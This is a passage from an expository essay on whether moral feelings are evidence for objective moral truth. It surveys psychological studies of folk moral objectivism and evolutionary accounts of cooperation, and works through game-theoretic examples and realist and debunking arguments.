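*Can only one person be right?* (Heiphetz and Young, 2016) reports three studies of children aged four to six (84, 137 and 111 participants) and adults (49, 119 and 115). In the first, Heiphetz and Young described pairs of people who disagreed about facts, matters of opinion or morality, and asked, "Can only one person be right, or can both of these people be right?" Some of the moral questions had an obvious answer, such as whether it is better to share with someone or to pull their hair. Others were harder, such as whether it is better to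 help someone with a project or to make them cookies.

Children were about as likely to say that only one person could be right on the obvious moral questions as on questions of fact. Adults were less likely to say this about the moral questions than about the factual ones. When the disagreement was about which of two kind acts was better, every adult said each time that both people could be right.

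Children also gave the objectivist answer more often than adults did on matters of opinion, so their objectivism about morality may partly reflect a general tendency to think that questions have one right answer. But they already distinguished between kinds of moral question. In the third study, both children and adults gave more objectivist answers to obvious questions than to dilemmas, such as whether a girl should steal medicine for her sick mother. The gap was 0.70 standard deviations among children and 1.75 among adults.

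Schmidt, Gonzalez-Cabrera and Tomasello (2017), in *Children's developing metaethical judgments*, examined whether it matters who is disagreeing. They tested 136 children in a German city (48 four-year-olds, 40 six-year-olds and 48 nine-year-olds). The children watched videos in which a puppet was about to tear up another puppet's drawing or pull her hair. A puppet called Max said this was wrong, and another said it was okay. For some children, the puppet who disagreed with Max came from their own area. For others, it was a worm-like creature from a distant planet whose people eat grass, hate ice cream and never sleep.

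The experimenter asked which puppet was right, and then whether only one or both could be right. On the moral questions, the four-year-olds sided with Max 69% of the time, the six-year-olds 97% and the nine-year-olds 93%. When both puppets were local, children of all three ages mostly said only one could be right. Nine-year-olds were more willing to say both could be right when the second puppet came from the other planet, but four- and six-year-olds were not.

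This is weak evidence that children become more relativist about distant strangers as they grow up, because the difference between the age groups was not statistically significant. The nine-year-olds were not firm objectivists about physical facts either. When the puppets disagreed about whether someone could turn a stone into a real elephant, these children did not reliably say that only one puppet could be right.

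The study also can't show whether children distinguish morality from taste, because of how the experimenter taught them the task. She had two puppets disagree about whether ice cream tastes good, and said she was completely certain that only one could be right. She then said that both could be right about a toy cube.

### Adults' answers

Goodwin and Darley (2008), in *The psychology of meta-ethics*, compared morality with taste more directly. They gave 26 statements about facts, ethics, social conventions and taste to 50 Princeton undergraduates in one experiment, and to 71 undergraduates and five theology students in another. The statements about taste dealt with the arts, not food, such as that Frank Sinatra was a better singer than Michael Bolton.

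In the first experiment, students said whether each statement was true, false, or "an opinion or attitude". In the second, they said whether there could be a correct answer about whether it was true. The researchers then picked five statements that each student felt strongly about and told the student that someone else disagreed. They asked whether the other person was surely mistaken or whether possibly neither of them was. They combined the answers to the two questions into an objectivity score. A response scored 3 if the student called the statement true or false and thought the other person was surely mistaken, and 1 if the student called it an opinion and thought that neither need be mistaken. Mixed answers scored 2.

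| Kind of statement | Called true or false (first experiment)* | Can have a correct answer (second experiment) | Objectivity score (first) | Objectivity score (second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | 84% | 89% | 2.91 | 2.70 |
| Ethics | 37% | 53% | 2.56 | 2.60 |
| Convention | 55% | 64% | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| Taste | 7% | 17% | 1.34 | 1.43 |

*"True" for statements that students tended to accept, "false" for those they tended to reject.

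When students faced a disagreement, they treated ethics much more like fact than like taste. In the second experiment, the difference between ethics and fact was not statistically significant, and 70% of responses about ethics received the highest score for objectivity. These scores probably exaggerate how objective morality seems in general, because the researchers asked students only about statements they felt strongly about.

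The answers about individual statements varied far more. In the first experiment, 68% of students said it was true that opening gunfire on a crowd is wrong, and 61% said the same about robbing a bank to pay for a holiday. Only 2% said it was true that abortion is permissible in the circumstances described, and 92% called the statement an opinion, about the same as the 91% of answers that called statements of taste opinions. In the second experiment, 83% thought there could be a correct answer about the bank robbery, but only 17% thought so about assisted death.

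Confidence alone does not explain these differences. Students agreed strongly that giving anonymously to charity is good, with an average of 5.42 on a six-point scale, but only 36% called it true. They also mostly agreed that Sinatra was the better singer, but only 3% called that true.

Most students did not treat all moral statements alike. In the first experiment, 37 of the 50 students called some true or false and others opinions. In the second, 67 of the 76 thought some moral statements could have a correct answer and others could not.

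### What the questions measured

Pölzler argues that these experiments don't show what realists need, because many people who are not realists would give the same answers. Suppose a student thinks an act is wrong if her society condemns it. She can say it is true that robbery is wrong, and that there is a correct answer, because her society condemns robbery. Pölzler therefore thinks the first stage of each experiment tested only whether students thought moral statements could be true at all. Even on that question, 62% of the moral answers in the first experiment and 47% in the second were negative.

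The questions about disagreement have a similar problem. The other person was supposedly in the same study, and so probably from the same society. The student who thinks her society decides what is wrong would say this person was mistaken about robbery. Her answer would look objectivist, although she thinks robbery would be fine if her society approved of it.

Separating these views requires asking about people from different societies. In 2004, Nichols described to participants two men from different cultures, John and Fred, who disagree about whether it is okay to hit people just because you feel like it. Each says that everyone he knows agrees with him. Across five experiments using cases like this, between 22% and 42.5% of participants said that neither man was right independently of what people think. Most chose an objectivist answer, but Nichols had excluded participants who also seemed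 to be relativists about ordinary physical facts.

Pölzler concludes that most people are neither consistent realists nor consistent anti-realists, because they treat some moral questions as objective and others as not. He thinks this undermines the argument from moral experience, since realism is usually a claim about all moral judgments. A realist could instead defend the weaker claim that there is at least one objective moral truth. If people experience the wrongness of cruelty as objective, this might be evidence for that claim, whether or not they treat abortion as an objective question.

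More recent studies suggest that people lean further towards relativism. Pölzler and Wright (2019), in *Empirical research on folk moral objectivism*, describe their own study, which offered participants several kinds of anti-realist answer. Participants gave anti-realist answers 87% of the time when asked about morality in general and 92% of the time when asked about particular issues. But Pölzler and Wright admit that the study may have inflated these figures by offering considerably more anti-realist answers than realist ones. They also doubt that existing studies measure beliefs about objectivity, since some participants may have no view about such an abstract question and just choose whatever answer sounds reasonable.

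People can call a moral question a matter of opinion without treating it like a choice of ice cream. In two of their studies, Heiphetz and Young also asked participants which of the two people who disagreed they liked more. Adults usually preferred the person who agreed with them, even on controversial questions where they thought both people could be right. Someone may tell a psychologist that abortion is a matter of opinion and still refuse to marry a person who disagrees about it, but few people would refuse to marry someone over a favorite ice cream flavor.

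### Why moral demands might feel external

In *The difference between ice cream and Nazis* (2018), the philosopher Kyle Stanford asks why people experience moral demands as independent of their own wishes, a tendency he calls externalization. Natural selection gets people to eat by making them want food, without making them feel required to want it. It could presumably have made people enjoy sharing in the same way. Stanford thinks externalization evolved because it protected cooperative people from exploitation.

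Suppose that people meet in pairs and each can share food with the other. To use invented numbers, sharing leaves the giver 2 units worse off and the receiver 5 units better off. Two sharers therefore each gain 3. When a sharer meets someone who keeps everything, the sharer loses 2 and the other gains 5. Two people who keep everything gain nothing.

If half the population shares and people meet at random, sharers average (0.5 × 3) + (0.5 × −2) = 0.5. Non-sharers average 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, so sharing will die out. If sharers instead insist on partners who also share, and find one nine times out of ten, they average (0.9 × 3) + (0.1 × −2) = 2.5, while non-sharers average 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. In this example, sharers do better when they find each other more than 70% of the time.

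To succeed, a sharer has to be willing to share and to avoid people who aren't. A woman who enjoys sharing, as she enjoys pistachio, has no reason to mind that others don't. If she thinks that everyone must share, whatever they feel about it, she will hold herself and her partners to the same standard. Stanford thinks this connection between what people demand of themselves and what they demand of others was especially useful when groups adopted new rules or applied old ones to new situations. People who felt bound by a new rule would expect their partners to keep it too, so natural selection would not have to produce a separate dislike of each new kind of rule-breaker.

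Ruse and Joyce had already suggested that believing in objective obligations makes people more likely to meet them. Pölzler and Wright describe some supporting experiments, in which people prompted to think of morality as objective were less likely to cheat in a lottery and more likely to give to charity. It is not clear how well such results replicate. Stanford's hypothesis adds a reason why people would care so much whether others meet the same obligations.

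One objection is that an ordinary preference could have the same effect as a belief that something is objectively wrong. A man who likes a quiet house may keep quiet himself and refuse to live with noisy people, without thinking that noise is objectively wrong. Similarly, people might have evolved to want everyone around them to share. Stanford can answer that such a preference would have to arise separately for each new rule, but a general desire for everyone to follow the group's rules might be enough.

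### Whether people prefer partners who think morality is objective

Moss, Montealegre and colleagues (2025), in *Signaling (in)tolerance*, raise another objection, citing a 2018 paper by Davis and Kelly. If morality depends on people treating its demands as objective, it is hard to see why they treat so many moral questions as relative. Stanford expects a mixture of answers, because he thinks people see moral demands as partly objective and partly subjective. But the more often people give relativist answers, the less externalization seems to explain.

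Moss and colleagues think that calling a moral question objective or relative instead serves to show others how far one will tolerate disagreement. In their first study, 210 Americans read a survey answer supposedly given by a man called John. In one version, John said that when people disagree about a moral issue, at most one answer can be correct. In the other, he said that each person can be correct by their own moral standards. Readers thought the relativist John was more tolerant and empathetic, had a better character and would make a better neighbour, friend or colleague. A second study, in which 200 people each rated both an objectivist and a relativist, found the same. These participants also thought the objectivist took morality more seriously.

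These results seem to count against Stanford's hypothesis, which implies that objectivists should have made attractive partners. But the hypothesis concerns people who share a rule, and participants in these two studies were not told whether John shared their moral views. A third study included this information. Its 440 participants each rated 16 people on specific issues such as racial discrimination. Participants thought relativists had better characters than objectivists when the person disagreed with them about the issue, but when the person agreed, they thought objectivists had better characters, as Stanford would expect. Even then, they did not significantly prefer objectivists as social partners.

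Participants most strongly preferred objectivists who agreed with them when the issue was incest between a father and daughter, racial discrimination or shooting into a crowd. The researchers noticed this only after seeing the results, so it is just a suggestion for further study. It fits the idea that people most want others to be firmly committed where the harm would be greatest.

Moss and colleagues then tested whether people adjust their own answers to suit their audience. They asked 352 people to answer in whatever way would impress someone who agreed or disagreed with them about a moral issue. Participants gave more relativist answers for someone who disagreed, and 67% thought it was more important to seem tolerant than committed to that person, compared with 21% when the other person agreed. In a fifth study, the researchers told 1,094 participants that a future participant who agreed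 or disagreed with them would judge their answers, but didn't ask them to make a good impression. This made no detectable difference. Participants may not have cared what an anonymous stranger thought of them, or concern for reputation may have little influence on these judgments.

None of these studies is a strong test of Stanford's hypothesis. The participants were Americans answering online, many of whom live in a society that values tolerance, and they had nothing to lose by choosing a bad partner. They also judged people by those people's survey answers about moral disagreement, and someone who says that both sides can be right may still refuse to do business with a cheat.

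### Whether the explanation removes the evidence

If Stanford is right, selection would have made people experience moral demands as external whether or not any demands existed independently of human attitudes. People who share benefit from holding themselves and their partners to the same rule, and they would benefit just as much if the rule had no authority beyond those attitudes. The experience is therefore equally likely whether moral realism is true or false, so it is not evidence for or against realism.

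People can also feel bound by terrible rules. A family may believe it must cut off a daughter who marries an outsider, and may despise neighbours who don't do the same. Externalization could help hold such a community together as well as it does a community of generous hunters. The feeling that a demand comes from outside is therefore a poor guide to whether the demand is right.

Stanford's account does leave room for a more modest kind of externality. In the United States, it is wrong to drive on the left, and one driver's preference can't change this, although Americans could change it by adopting a different rule. A hunter who dislikes sharing may similarly be subject to a rule that he did not choose and cannot change alone. If wrongness consists in breaking rules of this kind, the sense of an outside demand is accurate. Goodwin and Darley's students seem to have recognised such rules,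 because 86% called a statement about driving on the left true. Moral realists want more than this, because they think that cruelty would still be wrong if everyone approved of it.

Other evidence suggests that people's impression that morality is objective is affected by things that have little to do with whether it is. According to Pölzler and Wright, people give more objectivist answers after researchers make them feel disgust, make them want to punish someone, or lead them to think that more people agree with them. Pölzler and Wright discuss whether such findings support a debunking argument against beliefs about moral objectivity. The argument might also count against relativism, since people may give relativist answers only because they haven't been made to feel disgust.

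Ayars and Nichols reply that widespread agreement can be a sign of an objective fact. This is reasonable when people have reached their views independently. If a hundred travellers who have never met describe the same mountain, it is probably there. But almost everyone also agrees that honey tastes good, and shared receptors and evolutionary history explain that agreement. Agreement that cruelty is wrong is good evidence of an objective truth only if shared psychology doesn't explain it equally well.

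Relativist answers may also reflect more careful thinking. The National Humanities Center's *Do People Actually Believe in Objective Moral Truths?* (2010) describes a study that included puzzles people could solve only by considering several possibilities. Those who solved them gave more relativist answers about morality. This doesn't show that relativism is true, because being good at imagining other points of view might make someone more perceptive about morality or just more polite about disagreement.

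Realists can accept all this and still believe that cruelty is wrong. They would lose only the argument that it must be objectively wrong because it seems so. They could still argue from the victim's suffering, for example, though they would have to explain why that suffering matters independently of anyone's attitudes.

### Whether ice cream could be good objectively

The comparison also assumes that ice cream is not good objectively. The philosopher Claire Kirwin questions this and argues that it may be.

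The sisters' disagreement does not rule this out. Two novels can both be good, and a reader who loves one and is bored by the other is mistaken only if he concludes that the boring one has no merit. Pistachio might likewise have merits that the sister who can't stand it is unable to appreciate. On this view, ice cream and cruelty seem different because everyone has to refrain from cruelty but nobody has to eat ice cream.

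If this is right, tastiness could still be objective even though people who dislike a flavour aren't mistaken. But the view risks making far too many things good. Dung beetles are as keen on dung as people are on ice cream. If liking something is a way of appreciating its goodness, dung may be objectively good too, and humans may be unable to appreciate it. Someone who accepts the goodness of ice cream but not of dung needs a reason that doesn't rely on human taste.

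Even if ice cream might be objectively good, liking it isn't evidence that it is, because people would have evolved to like sugar and fat either way. Kirwin's position therefore challenges the assumption that ice cream is obviously not good in itself, but it doesn't show that people can learn that ice cream is good from craving it.

*Why I Believe in Objective Tastiness* parodies moral realism to make it look as absurd as objective tastiness. But its example of expensive beef boiled until grey may make objective tastiness seem somewhat plausible to many readers. A diner who prefers the grey beef can seem to be missing something, and people do argue about food as if one side could be right. If an impression of objectivity is always some evidence of objectivity, there must be some evidence that tastiness is objective too.

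Realists can answer that the impression of objectivity is much weaker for beef than for cruelty. Most people who call grey beef gross will admit, if pressed, that it is fine for those who like it, and few will say the same about burning cats. But the difference doesn't hold for every moral question. In Goodwin and Darley's second experiment, an average of 17% of students thought there could be a correct answer about statements of taste, the same percentage as for the statement about assisted death. If seeming objective is evidence of objective truth, it supports objective truths about taste about as well as it supports them about assisted death.

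Stanford's hypothesis could explain why we have a stronger impression that cruelty is objectively bad than that grey beef is, even if neither is. A neighbour who likes cruelty may be dangerous, while liking grey beef harms no one else. People whose ancestors had to choose partners carefully would tend to insist that everyone reject cruelty, and to let others eat what they liked.

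## Moral feelings as detectors of cooperation

The sweet taste of ice cream is good evidence that it contains sugar, though liking it is no evidence that it is good in itself. Moral feelings may likewise be poor evidence of the objective duties many realists believe in but good evidence of something more ordinary, and cooperation is the most promising candidate. If gratitude, guilt and resentment evolved because they helped people live and work together, they may carry information about whom to rely on and which rules keep a group working.

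### Kin, favours and partners

Biologists explain help between relatives by kin selection. A gene that makes people help their relatives can spread because relatives often carry copies of it. According to Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping when r × B > C, where r is how closely the two are related, B is the benefit to the relative and C is the cost to the helper. For full siblings r is 1/2, and for first cousins it is 1/8. Suppose giving away food costs a woman 2 units of reproductive success and gives the recipient 5. Selection favours giving it to her sister, since 1/2 × 5 = 2.5, but not to her cousin, since 1/8 × 5 is about 0.6. O'Connor (2019), in *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology*, reports that most theorists trace the earliest moral feelings, including tenderness towards relatives and distress at their pain, to kin selection.

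Reciprocity could explain help between people who are not related. Suppose two neighbours each decide whether to help the other. O'Connor gives these payoffs for a game of this kind, known as the prisoner's dilemma:

| Your payoff | The other helps | The other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| You help | 2 | 0 |
| You refuse | 3 | 1 |

Refusing leaves each person better off by 1, whatever the other does. If the two meet only once, selection favours refusing, although both would do better if both helped.

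Repeated meetings can change this. Someone who plays "tit-for-tat" helps at the first meeting and then copies what the partner did last time. Over ten meetings, two tit-for-tat players always help and get 20 each, while two people who always refuse get 10 each. When a tit-for-tat player meets a refuser, the refuser gets 3 once and 1 nine times, for a total of 12, and the tit-for-tat player gets 0 once and 1 nine times, for a total of 9.

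Tit-for-tat loses to a refuser in a direct contest, but its players do well with each other. If half the population plays it and people pair up at random for ten meetings, its players average (20 + 9) ÷ 2 = 14.5, and refusers average (12 + 10) ÷ 2 = 11. Tit-for-tat does better whenever more than one person in nine plays it. Gratitude and anger could make people behave roughly this way without calculating anything, because a grateful person returns help and an angry one withholds it.

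Guilt may help repair cooperation after mistakes. If one tit-for-tat player fails to help by accident, the partner refuses next time, the first player refuses the time after that, and they keep alternating between payoffs of 3 and 0. Each then averages 1.5 instead of 2. An apology could end the cycle, but a cheat can apologise too. O'Connor argues that apologies therefore have to lower the apologiser's payoff or be hard to fake.

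An apology that requires a sacrifice can separate sincere people from cheats. Suppose a wronged partner refuses to help until she gets an apology, so that both people get 1 per meeting, and ten meetings remain. A sincere person who apologises will get 20 instead of 10. A cheat who apologises will get 3 instead of 1 at the next meeting, and then lose her help again. If apologising means giving up 4, it is worthwhile for the sincere person, who gains 10, but not for the cheat, who gains 2. This could explain why guilty people make large sacrifices to make amends and accept punishment. O'Connor adds that guilt has no distinctive facial expression, which makes it unlikely that it evolved only as a signal. But if expressions of guilt are even slightly trustworthy, a smaller sacrifice will be enough.

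A third explanation, partner choice, applies when people can choose whom to deal with. A person known to be honest gets more offers, and being honest is usually the surest way to seem honest. This could explain why people admire trustworthiness, feel shame and care so much about gossip. O'Connor cites an estimate that gossip takes up 60–70% of conversation. Stanford's account of why moral demands feel external also relies on partner choice.

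Different kinds of cooperation call for different feelings. *The Evolution of Moral Cognition* (Cosmides, Andres Guzman and Tooby, 2019) argues that people have several evolved systems for social life, each of which responds to its own cues. For example, two hunters who each make a kill on half of all days, independently of each other, go hungry half the time if they don't share, but only a quarter of the time if they do. But if the amount of food depends on effort, sharing with someone lazy is a loss. Cosmides and colleagues therefore expect people's sense of what they ought to share to depend on whether they think a shortage came from bad luck or laziness. A feeling that changed in this way would be a detector in much the same sense as a sweet taste.

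### Moral facts as facts about cooperation

Sterelny and Fraser (2017), in *Evolution and Moral Realism*, use this kind of history to defend a form of moral realism. They think moral truths are principles that belong to the best sets of rules a group could adopt, or to sets nearly as good. Such rules produce large benefits from cooperation and distribute them fairly enough that almost everyone has a reason to keep cooperating. There may be several good sets, and the best rules depend on the group's size and way of life.

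Whether a rule has these effects doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of it. Even if a whole village approved of letting the headman's sons take whatever they like, the rule would still discourage people from working together. So Sterelny and Fraser's moral facts are independent of opinion, as realism requires, although they depend on what human beings are like.

If this is right, moral facts can help explain moral beliefs. Sterelny and Fraser describe three ways in which they might do so:

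- People notice how their acts make others feel, and natural selection has shaped them to enjoy the effects of generosity and dislike those of cruelty.
- People see how life goes for neighbours who follow different rules, for example whether they have friends who help them or are stuck in feuds.
- Groups with rules that support cooperation tend to do better, so their rules spread.

Sterelny and Fraser apply this to the rule against inflicting severe pain for fun. They think the rule belongs to most good sets of rules, and that people have come to accept it partly because it is true. They conjecture that people would have felt differently about cruelty if cooperation had required wide support for cruel punishments. People's belief in the rule would then be sensitive, meaning that they would not have held it if it had been false.

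They also argue that true moral beliefs help people succeed, as an accurate map does. Someone who can tell which principles lead to fair dealing will choose better partners. Such a person can also improve a family, club or workplace by following those principles and confronting people who don't do their share, even if the wider society stays the same.

Sterelny and Fraser claim only a partial vindication of moral beliefs, which they compare to ancient astronomy. Ancient astronomers were wrong about almost all general matters, including whether the earth moves, but sailors could still recognise stars and steer by them. Beliefs about witches gave no such help, since burning witches didn't save crops.

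Moral beliefs can go wrong because people have reasons to accept their community's rules even when those rules make cooperation harder. Where men and women are forbidden to talk to each other, for example, a man who ignores the rule seems strange and unpredictable, so he has a reason to accept it. This source of error was mostly absent from astronomy, because a sailor had no comparable reason to share his neighbours' mistakes about the stars. Sterelny and Fraser suggest that moral beliefs may have been more accurate among early foragers, who were fairly equal and knew each other well, than in the first states, where elites could promote rules that served themselves.

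### What other societies praise

If moral feelings respond to cooperation, people everywhere should tend to praise it. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, tested this in 60 societies chosen to represent every inhabited region. They used game theory to identify seven kinds of cooperative behaviour, then searched anthropologists' descriptions of the societies for signs that people considered each kind morally good or bad. The search produced 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources.

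The paragraphs contained 962 judgments about the seven behaviours, and 961 were positive. The exception came from Chuuk, a group of islands in the Pacific, where people admired open theft because it showed that the thief did not fear others. Even there, seven other paragraphs described respect for property as good.

| Behaviour considered good | Societies in which the researchers found it |
|---|---|
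| Respecting others' property | 90% |
| Helping family | 78% |
| Helping one's group | 73% |
| Returning favours and injuries | 72% |
| Respecting superiors | 58% |
| Being brave | 53% |
| Dividing disputed goods fairly | 15% |

A society not counted in one of these percentages did not necessarily reject the behaviour, since the researchers may have found nothing written about it there.

The 961 positive judgments are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers told coders that a mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as approval. These terms are already favourable, and an anthropologist describing people who disapproved of the same behaviour might have written "nepotism" or "greed" instead. Two of the three coders had also co-written the study. Before the three discussed their differences, the third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, agreed with the other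 two only moderately overall and hardly at all about fairness.

Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the work to another 196 societies. They compiled lists of words associated with each of the seven values and counted them by computer in the anthropologists' texts. They again found most of the values in most societies and in every region, with small differences by region and by how people got their food. The larger sample makes it less likely that the pattern was an accident of which societies the first study included. But word counts are better evidence of what anthropologists wrote about than of exactly what people approved of.

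Both studies tested whether people consider cooperation good, but did not test whether everything they consider good is a kind of cooperation. Many societies also have moral rules about food, sex and the sacred. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* (2025) questions whether current theories cover the full range of moral concerns outside the West, and starts instead from traditional lists of acts that people believed would bring divine punishment.

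Universal approval would not show that moral feelings are accurate detectors either. Moral approval is informative about rules, as a sweet taste is about sugar, only if it is stronger for rules that support cooperation than for rules that damage it.

### Whether selection shaped moral judgment at all

Levy and Levy, who defended debunking arguments against Mogensen's objection, question the biology behind them in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science*. Among other things, they criticize Joyce's hypothesis that people evolved a special moral sense, which helped them resist cheating when cooperation was better in the long run. They point out that people face similar temptations when they should be storing food for the winter, so by Joyce's reasoning, evolution should have produced a general sense of what one ought to do, not a specifically moral one.

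Joyce also cites research by the psychologist Elliot Turiel, who found that American children can tell moral rules from conventions by about the age of three. But Levy and Levy describe a study in which Indians treated as moral many rules about food and clothing that Americans treated as conventional. In other studies, children did not make the distinction until much later, sometimes in their late teens. Brain scans don't support a single moral sense either. When researchers compared judgments about harmful, dishonest and disgusting acts, they found no brain area that was active for all judgments of wrongness and only for those. The scans are weaker evidence because, as Levy and Levy accept, selection could have adapted several existing parts of the brain to a new purpose.

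They also doubt Street's claim that selection strongly influenced what people value. Attitudes to slavery and to the position of women have changed greatly within a few centuries, which is too fast for genetic evolution. Kin selection does not always favour helping relatives. If the sister in the example above gained only 3 from the food, the woman would do better to keep it, since her sister's gain multiplied by their relatedness is only 1/2 × 3 = 1.5. The models also explain behaviour but not beliefs. A mother can feed her child out of affection without believing that she has a duty to do so.

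Even a universal rule need not come from genes. People everywhere cover their heads in strong sun, presumably because they have all found the same solution to the same problem. Levy and Levy think a very general rule against harming others indiscriminately could have arisen in the same way. More specific rules, such as those about whom one may harm and how much of a windfall one should share, vary a great deal. This is compatible with Curry and colleagues' results, because their categories are so broad that two societies can both respect property and still disagree completely about what anyone may own.

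O'Connor thinks the evidence rules out the view that morality is almost entirely learned. Children show empathy very early, and sociopaths can reason and learn well but seem to lack normal guilt. She concludes that biological evolution, culture and individual learning all contribute to morality. Her evidence mostly concerns feelings, while Levy and Levy's best evidence concerns judgments, so both could be largely right. People may have inherited a capacity for guilt and learned from their communities what to feel guilty about.

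If culture produced most moral beliefs, debunkers need a new argument. Levy and Levy point out that social learning has often led to true beliefs, as in science, so debunkers cannot simply assume that it spreads moral beliefs regardless of whether they are true. But social learning also spreads rumours and fashions, so realists still have to explain how moral beliefs came to be true.

Sterelny and Fraser can accept a large role for culture, since people learn from their neighbours' lives through culture, and successful groups use it to pass on their rules. Their account would be weaker if moral judgment were just a by-product of general intelligence, because then it would not have evolved to detect anything. A by-product can still be accurate, as reading is, but people need some way to check it. Claims about cooperation are easier to check than most moral claims. For example, the political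 economist Elinor Ostrom identified general conditions that help groups solve shared problems. Researchers can use such findings to test whether a rule supports cooperation without asking whether it feels right.

### Why anyone should care about cooperation

Suppose a traveller finishes a meal in a town he will never visit again and could easily leave without paying. In the repeated game, someone who knows that a meeting is the last one gets 3 by refusing help and only 2 by giving it. The traveller agrees that trust between strangers depends on people paying for what they eat, but asks why that should matter to him. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard calls this kind of question "the normative question". An explanation of why people think they ought to pay does not seem to answer it.

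Joyce makes the same point against naturalists. According to Veit's *Modeling Morality* (2019), Joyce thinks rationality could vindicate morality's objectivity only by supplying a requirement that binds people whatever they want. Facts about cooperation give people reasons only if they care about its benefits, so they give no reason to the traveller who has already had his meal. Veit agrees. He accepts that moral rules are usually in people's long-term interest, but denies that this is what people mean by objective morality. He thinks Sterelny and Fraser defend realism only by redefining it.

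Sterelny and Fraser reply that people don't normally decide case by case whether to be moral. Cheating benefits people too rarely to make that worthwhile, so selection has made them care about moral rules even when breaking one would benefit them. Borrowing Dennett's term, they call this commitment "ballistic" because, like a thrown ball, it carries on without further decisions. The traveller will probably pay because he would feel bad if he didn't. They say that this doesn't explain moral authority or show that it is an illusion.

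It explains why the traveller will pay, but not why he should. A man brought up to avenge every insult to his family may be just as firmly committed, but his commitment is no reason to think he ought to kill anyone.

Sterelny and Fraser have a better answer to the charge of redefinition. Ancient sailors had badly mistaken ideas about the stars, but they were still talking about the stars. If most people think moral rules bind everyone regardless of what they want, they may similarly be wrong about the nature of moral facts but right that cruelty and fraud are forbidden. Sterelny and Fraser accept that if this kind of authority is essential to the ordinary idea of a moral rule, then strictly speaking there may be no moral facts, though there would still be something much like them.

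Curry (2006), in *Who's Afraid of the Naturalistic Fallacy?*, rejects the normative question with his own comparison to sweetness. If people have evolved to prefer sugary food, he argues, it makes no sense to complain that evolution can't tell us whether such food is really sweet, because there is no standard of sweetness apart from human psychology. He thinks the same is true of moral goodness. Every justification has to stop somewhere, and he follows Hume in stopping at human feelings.

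A realist can't give this answer. Curry compares moral goodness to sweetness, which depends on the taster, while Sterelny and Fraser's moral facts are more like sugar, which is there whether or not anyone tastes it. Both views rely on much the same science, so the science doesn't settle which comparison is right.

Street replies to naturalists that people use their evolved values to decide which natural facts are the moral ones, and that reply also applies here. Sterelny and Fraser could answer that moral words refer to facts about cooperation because moral thinking developed partly in response to those facts, whatever people now believe about them. In the same way, "water" referred to H₂O before anyone knew chemistry. But then creatures with a different history could have different moral truths. If Darwin's bee-like people could not live together unless sisters killed their brothers, killing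 them would apparently be right. Sterelny and Fraser would ask whether a less deadly rule would work as well, but many realists would say that the killing was wrong even if nothing else worked.

### Cooperation against outsiders

Many of the feelings that hold a group together also help it fight other groups. Cosmides and colleagues note that people often praise a man for killing a rival from another group, but react with anger and shame when he kills one of their own. They add that a behaviour isn't moral just because it was adaptive. Curry and colleagues counted going to war for one's group and favouring its members as helping the group, and not stealing "from your group at least" as respect for property.

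Suppose two villages have 20 people each. If they trade, everyone gains 2. If one village raids the other, each raider gains 3 and each victim loses 5. The raiders do better than they would by trading, and courage and loyalty help them succeed. Across both villages, though, trade brings a total gain of 80 and the raid a total loss of 40. So the rules that work best for the raiders' village differ from those that work best for everyone, and the raiders can't learn from facts about cooperation which group to consider.

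Curry and colleagues argue that people condemn cooperation only when it gets in the way of some greater cooperation. Robbers may be loyal to each other, but their robbery damages the cooperation that a whole town depends on. If the people of one village cooperate to raid another, the same argument would be a reason to condemn the raid, because both villages could gain from trade. But suppose the second village is too poor to trade and too weak to fight back. The raiders then have nothing to gain from peace, and it is hard to see how a theory based on mutual benefit can explain why they should leave their neighbours alone.

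Harman's example of children setting fire to a cat poses a similar problem, since the cat isn't a partner in cooperation. Sterelny and Fraser could say that a general rule against causing pain for fun makes people safer to live with, and that the rule covers cats too. But this seems to give the wrong reason. Most people think burning a cat is wrong because of what it does to the cat, not because the children may grow up to be bad neighbours.

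Some people's moral beliefs go well beyond what kin selection and reciprocity would lead us to expect. Levy and Levy mention the beliefs that people should not eat meat and should protect the interests of future generations. Animals and future people cannot return a favour. Those who hold these beliefs may have extended feelings that evolved for relatives and partners, or they may have reasoned their way beyond those feelings. Either way, the beliefs need support other than the claim that moral feelings detect cooperation.

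### What resentment could be evidence of

Suppose the members of a foraging band resent a hunter because they think he hides meat that he ought to share. Their resentment may be evidence that he has hidden meat, that the rule about sharing supports cooperation, or that he has a duty to share regardless of what anyone wants. Likelihood ratios help to compare how strongly the resentment supports each claim.

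Resentment toward a hunter is probably best treated as evidence that he has hidden meat. If people resented 90% of hunters who hid meat and 20% of those who did not, resentment would be 4.5 times as likely toward a hunter who hid meat (0.9 ÷ 0.2). Someone who began with even odds should then be about 82% confident that he hid it. These numbers are invented, but people who were often wrong about cheats would have lost food or useful partners.

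Resentment is much weaker evidence that the rule is good, because people also resent those who break bad rules. If 90% of violations of useful rules and 80% of violations of harmful ones caused resentment, the likelihood ratio would be only about 1.1, and someone who began with even odds should become about 53% confident that the rule was useful. Comparing bands that have the rule with bands that don't would give better evidence.

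Cooperation would have made resentment useful whether or not there is a duty to share that holds regardless of what anyone wants. The likelihood ratio is therefore one, so resentment is not evidence for or against such a duty, just as enjoying ice cream is not evidence for or against the claim that ice cream is good in itself.

Whether the feelings track moral truths therefore depends on what counts as a moral truth. If Sterelny and Fraser are right, someone who knows the hunter broke a rule supporting fair cooperation also knows he did something wrong. But if Joyce is right that moral requirements must bind people regardless of what they want, she knows only that he is a bad partner. Even on Sterelny and Fraser's view, these feelings are most informative about people who depend on each other, and may reveal little about what anyone owes strangers or animals.

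## Whether pleasure makes the taste a guide to value

Eating ice cream is pleasant. If pleasure is good, someone who likes ice cream is right to think she gets something good from eating it, even if the ice cream has no value of its own. Her liking would then be evidence of value, because liking a food is a fairly reliable sign that eating it will be pleasant. People who compare moral feelings with a taste for ice cream usually overlook this pleasure and ask whether ice cream is good in itself.

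This kind of goodness can differ between people. The sister who loves pistachio gets something good from it that the sister who can't stand it doesn't. Dung also doesn't raise the problem here that it raised for Kirwin. If dung beetles feel pleasure, dung may be good for them, and humans who avoid it aren't overlooking any merit in it. It may still be objectively true that pleasure is good for whoever feels it.

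### From pleasure to true beliefs about value

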